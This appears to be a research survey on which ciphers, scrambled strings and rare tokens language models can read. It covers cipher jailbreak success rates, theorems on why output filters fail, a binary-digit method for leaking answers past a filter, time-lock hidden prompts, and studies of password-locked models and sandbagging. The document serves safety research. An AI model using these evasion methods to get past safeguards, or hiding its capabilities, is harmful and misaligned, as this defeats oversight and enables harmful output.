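Huang and colleagues measured comprehension with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge. They encoded the questions, added ten encoded examples with correct answers, and labelled the choices with symbols instead of letters. The model had to read the code but write very little in it. They tested Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, all from 2024. Every model's accuracy fell steadily as dispersion or encoding length rose. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed completely when the code replaced every letter with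 a four- or five-digit number.

Accuracy dropped gradually, so there is no sharp line between codes a model understands and codes it doesn't, and an inventory would have to report the accuracy curve.

With a new random code for each attempt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 86.3% of 320 harmful requests within 20 attempts each, and GPT-4o answered 59.1% within 40. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini mostly refused when the code changed few letters and produced jumbled text when it changed nearly all of them. They gave harmful answers most often when the number of changed letters was between these extremes. A low attack success rate could therefore mean either that the code was too simple to get past safety training or that it was too hard for the model to understand.

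Stronger models seemed to handle harder codes. The codes that worked best against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus replaced 16 letters with two-digit numbers, while those that worked best against the smaller Haiku rearranged 12 letters. But codes that rearranged eight letters worked best against both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The researchers had searched for good settings mainly on the cheaper models, so this comparison is weak evidence of the hardest code each model could read.

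In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Rivasseau (2026) found that newer models can communicate in letter codes taught entirely in the prompt. Older models produced gibberish when they tried to use these codes.

Huang and colleagues suggest that difficult codes overload a model, leaving it too little computation to recognize harm. They contrast this with mismatched generalization, in which the failure comes from gaps in the safety data. Their results don't clearly separate the two, because under either explanation harmful answers should become more common as the text moves away from plain English, then disappear when the model can no longer read it. A better test would pair a harmful request in plain English with an unrelated task as demanding as decoding. If refusals weakened there too, overload would be the more likely explanation.

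### Learning the code or guessing the message

A model can answer a coded question correctly without learning the code. For example, "Whit os the cipotil nf Keayi?" looks like bad spelling, and a model could probably guess the question from the unchanged letters.

*ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) includes a control for this problem. In one version of the text, each replaced word or word fragment always gets the same substitute, so "school" might become "apple" throughout. In the control version, it gets a new random substitute each time, which leaves no code to learn. Both versions replace the same amount of text and leave the same words readable, so if a model does better on the consistent version, it should be because it learned the substitutions.

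Researchers tried this on six models and four harmless tasks. In one task, Llama 3.1 8B had to decide whether an Amazon product review was positive or negative after the researchers had scrambled 60% of the vocabulary.

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy, random substitutes | Accuracy, consistent code | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.1% | 67.8% | 4.7 |
| 10 | 61.8% | 67.6% | 5.8 |
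| 20 | 64.7% | 72.3% | 7.6 |
| 50 | 72.5% | 82.6% | 10.1 |

The model's accuracy was 72.3%, but it scored 64.7% when there was nothing to decode, so the first figure alone overstates its comprehension. The 7.6-point difference is still evidence of learning, and it grew with more examples. On two of the other tasks, extra examples had little effect.

Fang and colleagues also found that after repeated substitutions, Llama's internal predictions ranked the substitute above the original word as the likely next word. This didn't happen with random substitutes.

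Llama 3.1 70B showed no larger advantage than the 8B version, which is some evidence against the idea that bigger models learn new codes better. But both models come from 2024, and the code leaves so many ordinary words in place that it may not require much of the larger model's extra ability.

In *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?* (2025), researchers trained a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, specifically to solve letter-substitution codes. They used more than 250,000 prompts, each with its own random alphabet, so the network could not have memorized the answers. It learned to work out the alphabet from pairs of encoded and plain letters. It could often also decode letters missing from the examples, apparently by using how common each letter is in English. This shows that a Transformer can learn the skill, though not that a general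 chatbot has.

Decoding is much harder for a model when nobody tells it the mapping. *RASHID* (Bafna, Shim and colleagues, 2026) scrambled the letters of ten languages, including French, Hindi and Turkish, and presented the results to GPT-5.1 as unfamiliar languages with invented names. Given only the encoded text, GPT-5.1 produced unrelated English. It also failed when given step-by-step instructions for deciphering the text before translating it.

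Word lists, sample translations and grammatical notes helped, but GPT-5.1's translations were still far worse than those from the original languages. An automatic judge gave the worst possible score to any translation with a critical error. With all of these materials, only 11.9% of translations into English and 1% of translations out of English scored better than that.

A model may read a random letter substitution well when the prompt gives the full mapping, but fail when it gives only a dictionary. An inventory that lists such codes as understood is therefore misleading unless it includes what the prompt supplied.

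### Counting the codes

There are 26 choices for the letter that replaces "a", 25 for the one that replaces "b", and so on down to one for "z". Multiplying these gives 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶ alphabets, including the ordinary one. A computer that tested a billion alphabets a second would need almost 13 billion years to try them all.

Far fewer codes move only a few letters. There are 14,950 ways to choose four letters from 26, and 24 ways to arrange any four letters. One of those arrangements moves nothing, six swap only two letters and eight move only three. The other nine move all four, so 14,950 × 9 = 134,550 codes have a dispersion of exactly 4. The same method gives the other rows in this table.

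| Letters moved | Number of codes |
|---|---|
| 2 | 325 |
| 3 | 5,200 |
| 4 | 134,550 |
| 8 | About 2.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 16 | About 4.1 × 10¹⁹ |
| 26 | About 1.5 × 10²⁶ |

A developer could test every code that moves four letters in about 37 hours, at one code a second. Nobody could test every code that moves 16 letters, and there are more than 10³⁷ codes that replace 16 letters with two-digit numbers.

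Users can also chain familiar codes. Reversing "Nairobi" gives "iboriaN", and applying ROT13 to that gives "vobevnA". *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions* (Huang, 2024) collects 20 reversible transformations, including Base64, Morse code, reversed words and tripled vowels. Sequences of one, two and three transformations number 20, 400 and 8,000, for a total of 8,420.

That total is an upper limit because some sequences make no sense. For example, the rules for generating chains put JSON and LaTeX formatting last, and use Base64 only after any transformation that works on whole words. Other sequences cancel out, such as reversing a text twice, and some duplicate one another. A Caesar shift of 3 followed by ROT13 gives the same result as the two in the opposite order. Huang estimates that thousands of valid chains remain.

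With up to 25 random chains per request, the five models tested in 2024 gave harmful answers to between 83.8% and 91.2% of requests. Another model judged those answers without human checking, so the rates may be too high. In the study of random alphabets, human checking cut GPT-4o mini's rate from 82.2% to 64.1%.

### A rule in place of a list

A rule can describe a family of codes too large to list. The rule "letter substitutions that move up to eight letters" fits on one line and covers about 24 billion codes. If the rule also allows replacements of any length, the family is infinite. A grammar describes a programming language in the same way.

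The developer still has to find out how well the model reads the codes in the family. As with the Unicode encodings, a random sample of about 1,000 codes would be enough, whether the family has 134,550 members or 24 billion.

An average can hide differences between codes. The model may fail on a message in a code that moves e, t, a and o, but easily read the same message in a code that moves j, q, x and z. The developer could reduce this problem by grouping codes by the share of a typical text they change, as well as by dispersion. The entry should also state how many examples the prompt contained, so that another person could test a claim such as "reads 90% of messages".

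A rule covers only the families of codes that somebody thought to define. Users can hide a message in the last word of each sentence, or agree that a recipe for soup means a request for train times. These codes depend on word position or shared understanding, so measures of letter substitution can't describe them.

### Code tools

Many chatbots can now write and run programs, which lets them read far more codes. A short program can undo a substitution that changes all 26 letters as easily as one that changes four, so the difficulty that Huang and colleagues measured largely disappears.

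Programs can also decrypt modern encryption, which a model is unlikely to do reliably by itself. Townsend (2026) reported in *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* that encrypted instructions affected Grok because it could decrypt them with its code tool.

A model with a code-execution tool can probably read any code for which it has the key and a decoding program that runs within the tool's time and memory limits. This may be the most accurate rule, but it is so broad that it gives a safety tester little idea of where to start.

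### A theorem about output filters

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, no filter on a model's replies can work if users may have secret codes.

A publisher's chatbot might be allowed to discuss a new detective novel but not to reveal the murderer. Its filter would block "It was the gardener" and allow "Try chapter three". Glukhov and colleagues require a filter that blocks a message to also block any encoded version that the user knows how to decode, since that gives away the same secret.

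Let *S* be the set of all replies up to some maximum length, and *P* the set of replies that the filter allows. The user may know any reversible mapping *g* from *S* to itself, and the model can apply *g* to its reply when asked. The filter has no information about which mapping the user has. The theorem is that *P* must be either empty or the whole of *S*, so the filter must block every reply or allow every reply.

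The proof assumes the opposite and finds a contradiction:

1. Suppose the filter allows at least one reply, *a*, and blocks at least one other, *b*.
2. Let *g* be the mapping that swaps *a* with *b* and leaves every other reply alone. Applying it twice restores the original, so it is reversible.
3. If the model's real answer is *b*, it sends *g*(*b*), which is *a*. A user who knows *g* turns this back into *b*.
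4. The filter sees only *a* and can't rule out that the user knows *g*. To be consistent about meaning, it must block *a*.
5. But the filter allows *a*, which is a contradiction.

Glukhov and colleagues' own proof matches a group of blocked replies with an equally large group of allowed ones, but one pair is enough.

### What the theorem assumes

The user in the proof must already know that the gardener is a suspect to agree that "Try chapter three" means "It was the gardener", so the reply only confirms the suspicion. Glukhov and colleagues accept that real attackers usually don't know the forbidden text in advance and would need a general-purpose cipher. But most ciphers produce gibberish, which a filter can block without understanding it.

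A stronger version avoids both problems. The user asks the model to encode its answer in binary and send only one digit, using "Try chapter three" for 0 and "Try chapter four" for 1. By repeating this for each digit in separate conversations, the user can recover the whole answer without knowing any of it beforehand, while the filter receives only two harmless sentences. At eight digits per character, a 100-character answer would take 800 conversations. The model would also have to choose exactly the same answer every time, which present chatbots often don't do.

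Consistency about meaning is a very strict requirement, because in the proof it makes the filter block *a* merely because the user *may* know a code that turns it into *b*. Almost any sentence could be a code for something else, so a filter that treated every such possibility as a certainty would be useless. A practical filter can estimate which meaning is more likely and make some mistakes. The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't establish how often a good filter would fail.

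The model must also be able to apply whatever mapping the user chooses. Glukhov and colleagues noted that models in 2023 often couldn't do this, but that a model with a code tool might be able to. Newer models come closer, although the experiments with random alphabets show that models without tools still have limits.

For codes invented in conversation, the theorem's most important assumption is that the filter sees only the reply. If a user teaches the model a code in the prompt, the key is in the prompt too. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge in the revised paper, *Position* (2024), that the theorem doesn't cover a filter that reads both sides of the conversation or one that examines the model's internal computations.

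A filter that has the key to a code won't necessarily use it well. Huang and colleagues gave three models the full conversation, including the code, and asked them to screen Claude 3.5 Sonnet's input and output. Without a filter, Sonnet answered 73.8% of harmful requests within six attempts.

| Model used as the filter | Effect on the attack success rate | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
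| GPT-4o mini | Down 9 percentage points | 12% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Down to almost zero | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Down 10 percentage points | 0% |

Haiku blocked nearly everything, including harmless requests, so it would look like an excellent filter in a test of only harmful ones. Sonnet blocked none of the 100 harmless requests but missed most of the harmful ones, even though it was the same model as the one it was screening. It also tripled the cost of running the system.

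### The appeal to Rice's theorem

Glukhov and colleagues make a separate argument based on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about computer programs. The theorem covers properties of what a program does, rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general method can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

This follows from Alan Turing's earlier proof that no general method can decide whether any given program will eventually stop. Suppose somebody had a perfect method for detecting programs that print the murderer's name. To find out whether some unrelated program stops, they could write a new program that runs the unrelated one and then prints the name. The new program would print the name only if the unrelated one stopped, so the detector would solve Turing's problem and therefore can't exist.

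A user can put a program in a prompt and ask the model to carry it out. No filter could judge every possible program perfectly.

Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, because it concerns idealized machines with unlimited memory, whereas prompts, replies and computers are all finite. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this but still treat the theorem as a reason to expect difficulty, pointing to the long struggle to detect computer viruses.

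A cautious filter could also run a program for a limited time and block it if the result were still unclear, or it could block every program it couldn't verify. Rice's theorem rules out a filter that is always right, but it allows one whose only mistakes are blocking harmless programs.

### What the theorems leave open for an inventory

Neither result shows that an inventory of input channels is impossible. Glukhov's theorem is about judging replies when the filter doesn't know the user's code. An inventory lists the codes a model can read in incoming messages, which a developer can measure without solving the filter's problem.

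Rice's theorem doesn't make the inventory impossible either. A developer can find out whether a model reads a particular message by sending it and looking at the reply. Because a model accepts inputs only up to a fixed length, the number of possible messages is finite. There are far too many to test them all, so it is reasonable to sample from well-defined families of messages.

If a model could use only a short, known list of codes, Glukhov's theorem wouldn't apply to it, because the user could no longer choose an arbitrary mapping. The filter could try each code on the list. A rule that covers billions of codes helps a filter much less, because it doesn't show which one a user has chosen. An entry that gives such a rule might therefore be good documentation but of little use for screening.

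The theorem also doesn't prevent the model itself from refusing. Before it encodes an answer, the model has to work out what the user wants, and it can decline at that point.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

Later work doesn't require the user and the model to share a secret. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) consider a filter that has access to the whole prompt but runs much faster than the model.

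The argument uses a time-lock puzzle, a problem that is quick to set but slow to solve. In one kind, the solver starts with a number *r* and squares it *t* times, keeping only the remainder after division by *n*, the product of two large primes. The solver has to do the squarings one after another, but the puzzle's maker knows the two primes and can take a shortcut.

A toy version uses *n* = 55, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. Squaring ten times gives the remainders 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and 16. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Someone who knows that 55 is 5 × 11 can first divide 1,024 by 4 × 10 and keep the remainder, 24. Then 2²⁴ leaves the same remainder of 16. The shortcut saves little work here, but a great deal when *t* is huge.

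Ball and colleagues encrypt an instruction, using the solution to a time-lock puzzle as the key. They convert the puzzle and the encrypted text into a string that looks random, and use it to make the random choices in generating an ordinary-looking prompt. A model that knows the procedure can recover those choices from the prompt, solve the puzzle and read the instruction. If time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, a filter much faster than the model can't tell such a prompt from a harmless one.

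The proof shows that a model with this weakness *can* exist. Ball and colleagues construct one with a special mode that looks for hidden puzzles, and no ordinary chatbot is known to have such a mode. They argue that one counterexample is enough, because an outside regulator's filter would have to work for every model. This is a fair argument against a universal guarantee, but it gives no estimate of how often filters fail on the models people use.

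An earlier version of *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) also proved results for models that cooperate with the attacker by sharing a secret key or publishing a public one. Those results apply to more powerful filters, but someone would need to build or train the model to collude.

Their experiments are closer to everyday use. They sent 1,097 attack prompts to two small filters, first in plain English and then in several codes. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of the plain prompts and 88% of those in a Caesar cipher. ShieldGemma let through 79% and 92%, respectively. The test didn't include harmless prompts in the same codes as controls, but the increase for Llama Guard 2 is large and is what one would expect if the main model can read codes that its filter can't.

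Ball and colleagues conclude that a filter needs resources comparable to the model's and access to the model's internals. In the guard experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the filter was as capable as the model but still missed most harmful requests. This shows that matching the model's computing power isn't sufficient, though it may be necessary in the worst case.

*NeuroFilter* (2026) instead describes probes that read the model's internal activity and look for malicious requests before the model replies, so encoding the reply doesn't hide anything from them. In a test where Qwen 2.5 32B replied in a code that shifts each letter by three places, the probes stayed accurate in all but the earliest layers, though with slightly less confidence. This approach is a reasonable answer to Glukhov's theorem, which covers only filters that see the reply, but it doesn't address requests that arrive in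 code.

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) reports probes that worked even on ciphers and whole cipher families absent from the probes' training data. If this result holds, a safeguard would not need a list of every code. But those models had learned their ciphers through extra training, and nobody had tested the probes against attackers who adapted to them. Probes for codes taught in a prompt would also need the controls that revealed false signs of comprehension in Llama Guard.

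## Strings that look like noise, and a scan of the whole vocabulary

A letter substitution follows a rule, even if only one user knows it, but models can also recover the meaning of some strings that follow no rule anyone has stated. One begins "Each and : algebra dinner! absolutely 7 do): shortly" and then mixes scraps of English, German and program code. It stands for "Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms."

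Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, made hundreds of these strings and tested how well models understood them. Nobody wrote the strings by hand. A program searched for them in four steps:

1. Shuffle the words of the original text and insert some exclamation marks.
2. For each token, use the model's gradients, which estimate how a small change in the input would affect the output, to shortlist possible replacements.
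3. Make a batch of candidates that each differ from the current string by one token from the shortlist.
4. Ask how probable the original text would be as the model's translation of each candidate, keep the best candidate and go back to step 2.

The search looks for the string *x* with the highest total of log *P*(*S* | *x*), where *S* is the original text. Duan and colleagues summed this score over two models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, so that a string could not succeed just because of one model's quirks.

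### What the scrambled strings preserve

To test comprehension, Duan and colleagues scrambled a text and asked a question about it in plain English. One set had 100 texts with facts about invented companies and people, which no model could know from training. The other had 100 easy arithmetic problems. As a control, they used the shuffled text from step 1, before any search.

| Model | Facts: original | Facts: shuffled | Facts: scrambled | Arithmetic: original | Arithmetic: shuffled | Arithmetic: scrambled |
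|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (used in the search) | 89% | 55% | 93% | 85% | 20% | 42% |
| Vicuna 7B (used in the search) | 96% | 40% | 86% | 63% | 12% | 20% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 73% | 93% | 100% | 38% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 61% | 88% | 95% | 25% | 53% |
| Average of five models not used in the search | 98% | 54% | 80% | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The strings transfer between models. GPT-4o was not used in the search, yet it answered 88% of the factual questions and 53% of the arithmetic ones.

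The shuffled column shows how well a model can score by picking out keywords, since a shuffled text still contains every original word. The search roughly doubled the arithmetic score, so it must have restored some information about how the words fit together.

Most of the meaning still comes from ordinary words. The starfish example contains "seastar", "starfish", "arms" and all three numbers, although NUS Computing's *How AI Models Learn to Read* (2025), a feature from the university where several of the researchers work, describes the strings as having no recognizable words. When Duan and colleagues kept the original words out of the search, the results were much worse.

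A second control kept only the most influential 70% of each arithmetic problem's tokens, in their original order. Llama 3 70B scored 24% on these shortened texts. This score is weaker evidence than it seems that the scrambled strings carry more than keywords, because the published example of a shortened text has lost the number 14, and no model could solve a problem that depended on it.

### Training on scrambled text

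Duan and colleagues then trained models on scrambled text. They took LIMA, a set of 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers, shortened and scrambled the instructions, and left the answers in plain English. GPT-4o compared these models with models trained on the unscrambled instructions and rated the scrambled version better 49.71% of the time on average, which is practically a tie.

A model may learn mostly from the answers, so this doesn't show that it learns as much from scrambled instructions as from English ones. On a separate set of benchmarks, Gemma 2 9B scored 60.5% after training with either kind of instruction and 58.2% with the instructions left blank. Llama 3 70B provides better evidence, with scores of 63.1% after training with blank instructions, 74.8% with scrambled ones and 76.0% with English ones.

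A different experiment tested whether training makes models better at reading scrambled text. Four models trained on scrambled mathematics problems solved 31.8% of new scrambled problems on average, compared with 20.6% after training on the plain versions. The scrambled strings must therefore share something that a model can learn.

### How models get past the noise

Duan and colleagues propose that a model filters out irrelevant tokens and then works out how the remaining words fit together. To test the first part, they deleted one token at a time and measured how much the model's final internal state changed. Deleting a token from the original text usually changed it more than deleting one of the others.

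For the second part, Duan and colleagues compared the model's internal states on the scrambled and original texts. The two became much more alike as the model read the question. They conclude that the question helps the model put the keywords in order. This is plausible, since "How many geckos did Brandon sell?" makes it fairly clear who sold what. But both inputs end in the same question, so their internal states would probably converge to some extent whatever came before it. Repeating the measurement with unrelated texts before the same question would show how much of the effect comes from comprehension.

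### Prompts with twins

Earlier work searched for strings that preserve what a prompt does, rather than what a text means. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, collected 100 replies to an ordinary prompt *p\** and looked for another prompt *p* that made the same replies as likely as possible. They measured the distance between the two prompts by averaging

log *P*(*d* | *p\**) − log *P*(*d* | *p*)

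over replies *d* to the original prompt. This estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when both prompts make every reply equally likely.

For "Name two ways to aerate soil", the search found the twin "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", at a distance of 3.7. GPT-4's guess at the prompt, based on the same replies, was "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which reads far better but has a distance of 19.4. The guess leaves out the request for two ways, which the twin keeps through "két", the Hungarian word for "two".

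The twins also transferred between models. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 twins found on Vicuna 7B to other models and had GPT-4 judge whether each reply answered the original prompt. Gemini Pro's replies got the top mark for 75 twins, GPT-4's for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku's for 36, compared with 71 for Vicuna's. The search for these twins had started from GPT-4's readable guesses, so many probably kept ordinary words such as "aerate soil" that any model would recognize.

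### A language or a series of accidents?

If the strings formed a language, each part should keep its meaning when it moves or when the parts around it change. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, found traces of this. They searched for ten-token strings that made an open model, Pythia 6.9B, continue with a particular text. One string led to a phrase about the largest city in Arizona. Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in the string changed only "Arizona" in the phrase, to "Canada".

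Such neat substitutions are uncommon. About 3% of replacements changed exactly one word of the output. In those cases, the new token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one 59% of the time, which is not much better than chance.

The strings are also fragile. Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, built 20-token strings that made Llama 2 and Vicuna models produce a chosen sentence exactly. Removing or replacing one token broke more than 70% of the working strings, and deleting the punctuation broke 97%. The strings were only about a fifth of the way from random tokens to natural prompts on a measure of how predictable each token is from the one before.

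Melamed and colleagues likewise found that replacing a token usually did more damage to a twin than to a natural prompt. This is in some tension with the idea that models ignore the noise, although the test for twins is stricter. A twin has to reproduce a whole range of replies, while a model only has to answer a question about starfish after the prompt loses a few tokens.

Ordinary prompts have some of the same oddities. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete an average of 61% of the tokens in these prompts without changing what the model wrote next. In both kinds of prompt, the last token mattered most.

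These strings may be best described as damaged text, in which enough real words survive, in several languages, for a model to reconstruct the rest. They are related, since they transfer between models and practice on some helps with others. But the evidence doesn't support calling them a language. Nobody has found a vocabulary or grammar that would let a person write a new string, and every new text needs its own search. An inventory could describe the search method, the kind of text and the success rate, but not a rule for decoding the strings.

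### Tokens that training hardly touched

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, found that the searches that produce these strings favour tokens that are rare in the training data. They suggest that the model may have learned too little about such tokens, which could give them an unusually strong effect.

Under-trained tokens exist because developers often build a tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another. A username common in the first collection but almost absent from the second can get its own token, even though training barely adjusts the numbers that represent it. The most famous case is " SolidGoldMagikarp", from the GPT-2 tokenizer. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, confirmed that it was under-trained in GPT-J and Phi-2, which borrowed that tokenizer, but not in the GPT-2 models they tested.

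The method starts with the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it looks up for each token. Many developers use weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero throughout training. Tokens in the training text get regular updates that counteract this pull, but the embedding of a token that never appears keeps shrinking. An embedding with a small length, √(*e*₁² + *e*₂² + …), therefore suggests that its token was missing from the training text.

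Some models use the same embeddings for input and output. In these, every training step pushes all the tokens that never occur in much the same direction. Land and Bartolo average the embeddings of some tokens known to be unused, call the result *u*, and compute

1 − (*e* · *u*) / (‖*e*‖ ‖*u*‖)

for each token's embedding *e*. A value near zero means that the token points the same way as the unused ones.

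They then verify the most suspicious 2% of tokens. They test each one with several repetitive prompts that would get a model to produce almost any normal token. A token counts as under-trained if the model gives it a probability below 1% on every prompt.

To see what the 2% cutoff missed, they ran the verification on all 49,575 suitable tokens of OLMo, a model with public training data. They found 191 under-trained tokens, 175 of which were in the top 2%.

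Land and Bartolo typically found that 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary was severely under-trained. The number depends on the model as well as the tokenizer. Gemma 2B had 3,161 confirmed under-trained tokens and Gemma 7B had 800, although both use the same vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

Strange tokens can also show what was in the training text. In Cohere's Command R models, some tokens combined parts of England's flag emoji with invisible tag characters. Land and Bartolo traced them to a program that turns flag pictures on Wikipedia pages into emoji, so tag characters reach models through ordinary web text.

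### Testing every token

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every token in ten open models, without using embeddings to narrow the list. Each model had to repeat the token, spell it out and count its characters. The table gives the share of the vocabulary that failed for each of five models.

| Model | Vocabulary | Failed to repeat | Failed any of the three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
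| Qwen3.8 27B | 248,320 | 6.8% | 11.9% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 154,880 | 7.9% | 13.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 262,144 | 8.3% | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,256 | 9.1% | 17.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 32,000 | 9.6% | 19.5% |

These shares are far higher than Land and Bartolo's, mainly because the tests differ. Land and Bartolo counted a token only if the model gave it almost no probability even under very favourable prompts, while Tang and colleagues counted any token the model did not repeat exactly. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 tokens in Llama 3 8B. Tang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, its close successor, failed to repeat 11,733. An inventory that reports a share of "bad tokens" must also report the test that produced it.

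A model may understand a token that it fails to repeat. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (2025), Finke asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population". GPT-5 replied with a word that apparently means "people" in Malayalam, so it seems to have had a rough idea of the meaning. A model may also fully understand a word but miscount its letters.

Some failures do affect meaning. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a model given the name "fortawesome", a single token, described a game about building forts. When the name was written as "fort awesome", the same model described a library of icons. Five models answered only 43.7% of questions about things named by a sample of their problem tokens.

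Their repair changes how the text is split into tokens, without changing the text or the model. For each problem token, a program looks for other tokens that spell the same string and the model handles correctly. This fixed 85.1% of the problem tokens on average, and accuracy on the questions rose to 69.3%. The models could often read the same text when it was split differently, so the fault lay with the token rather than the word. The replacement table works for only one version of a model, so developers have to rebuild it after further training. Rebuilding it takes up to about two hours on eight graphics processors.

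Developers could also prevent some of these tokens. *From Where Words Come* (2026) found that 44% of the under-trained tokens in StarCoder2 3B, a model for programming, came from variable names and their parts. It recommends giving large code repositories less influence when building tokenizers.

### Why the same scan fails for sequences

A developer can finish a scan of single tokens because the vocabulary is a finite, known list. For Qwen3.8, three tasks for each token come to about 745,000 short prompts. The scan mostly identifies tokens the model handles badly, and it reveals little about which combinations of tokens the model can read. The starfish string, for example, is readable because of how its tokens combine.

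A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰ pairs and 10¹⁵ strings of three. At a million tests a second, testing every pair would take less than three hours, and testing every string of three would take almost 32 years. Cherepanova and Zou's strings have 20 tokens, and Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ strings of that length. Ordinary text can't produce every combination, because the tokenizer would split some of them differently, but far too many remain to test.

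Random sampling doesn't solve the problem either. It works for Unicode encodings and letter substitutions because every member of those families carries a message, so a sample shows what share a model can read. But nearly all random token sequences carry no message, and Cherepanova and Zou note that models usually respond to them by saying the question makes no sense. A sample of thousands could easily contain no readable strings. A directed search finds some, but a developer can't use it to learn how many others exist.

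## Finding abilities that ordinary prompting does not show

A model can fail a test on an encoding that it is able to read. In Erziev's sweep, the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 69 encodings only when the prompt didn't tell it to decipher them. A developer who always included that instruction would have recorded all 69 as unreadable.

Methods for drawing out abilities that ordinary prompting doesn't show are called capability elicitation. Researchers developed them mainly to find dangerous skills before a model's release. Someone listing a model's input channels might use them to correct mistakes like the 69 above, or to find channels nobody had thought to test.

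### A skill behind a password

It's hard to tell whether an elicitation method has found all of an ordinary model's abilities, because nobody knows what they all are. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by hiding a known skill. They trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the skill without the password.

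For writing programs, they built the model in three steps:

1. Train DeepSeek Coder 7B, an open model, on GPT-4's solutions to improve its programming. Its answers are the strong ones.
2. Train the much smaller Pythia 1B to imitate those answers. It does this badly, so its answers are the weak ones.
3. Train a fresh copy of DeepSeek Coder on both. The copy learns to give the strong answer when the password surrounds the problem and the weak answer when it doesn't.

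The usual password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most of the weak examples contained a wrong password, such as "Fluffy rugs are the best," so the model learned to respond to one particular sentence and not to any odd remark. The password works like an undocumented input channel, though it isn't quite one, because the finished model reads the problem with or without it. The researchers know exactly what triggers it and how well the model performs when it's triggered.

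Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model *possesses* a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt that supplies the capability doesn't count, so a model that can translate French words only with a dictionary in the prompt can't translate French. A capability is *hidden* from a developer who doesn't know which prompt to use. By this standard, the ability to read Byzantine musical symbols was hidden until somebody tried them. A random alphabet is different because the user has to supply the whole mapping. An inventory could use this distinction to separate codes the model can already read from codes the prompt has to explain.

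### Recovering the skill

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small set of examples. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on problems that lacked the password, paired with correct answers. The table shows roughly how many examples it took to recover most of the hidden performance.

| Task | Problems in the dataset | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | 3,837 | Often one |
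| Mathematics | 12,500 | Often one |
| Explaining a bug | 3,726 | Few, but recovery was incomplete |
| Multiple-choice questions | 15,439 | A few hundred |

Multiple-choice questions may have needed more examples because each answer is so short. A whole program gives the model much more to learn from.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that made many mistakes, the locked models performed better than Llama but often far below their hidden ability, regardless of the number of examples.

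Training on one kind of problem also restored skill at others. Training on 512 examples from a single branch or difficulty level of mathematics restored a model's skill across the whole subject. A model whose programming and mathematics skills were both locked could regain both after training on only one. This usually worked even when each kind of problem had its own password, although separate passwords had hidden the skills less well before this training. Recovery on the multiple-choice questions varied by subject.

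Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, because sometimes nobody can write good examples but a program can check whether an answer is right. The model produces its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers per round and trained on the best 64, for 50 rounds, or 32,000 answers in total. Fine-tuning often needed only one example. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the skill in programming and in explaining bugs. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating Pythia 1B and so rarely got an answer right by luck, which left training little to reinforce.

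These models may be unusually easy to unlock, because the researchers trained the skill shortly before hiding it. A channel that a model picked up from a few odd web pages might be harder to bring out. In a toy experiment on models with 18 million weights, those that learned the lock from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to unlock as those that learned it later. That's still not many examples, but the result may not hold for commercial models, which are much larger.

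*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that one correct example restored the performance of every model that was hiding a skill, but sometimes also improved models that were hiding nothing. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose withheld answers were much harder to elicit than those of a password-locked model. Hidden abilities may therefore have been easy to recover in 2024 partly because the password locks were weak.

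### The trigger stays unknown

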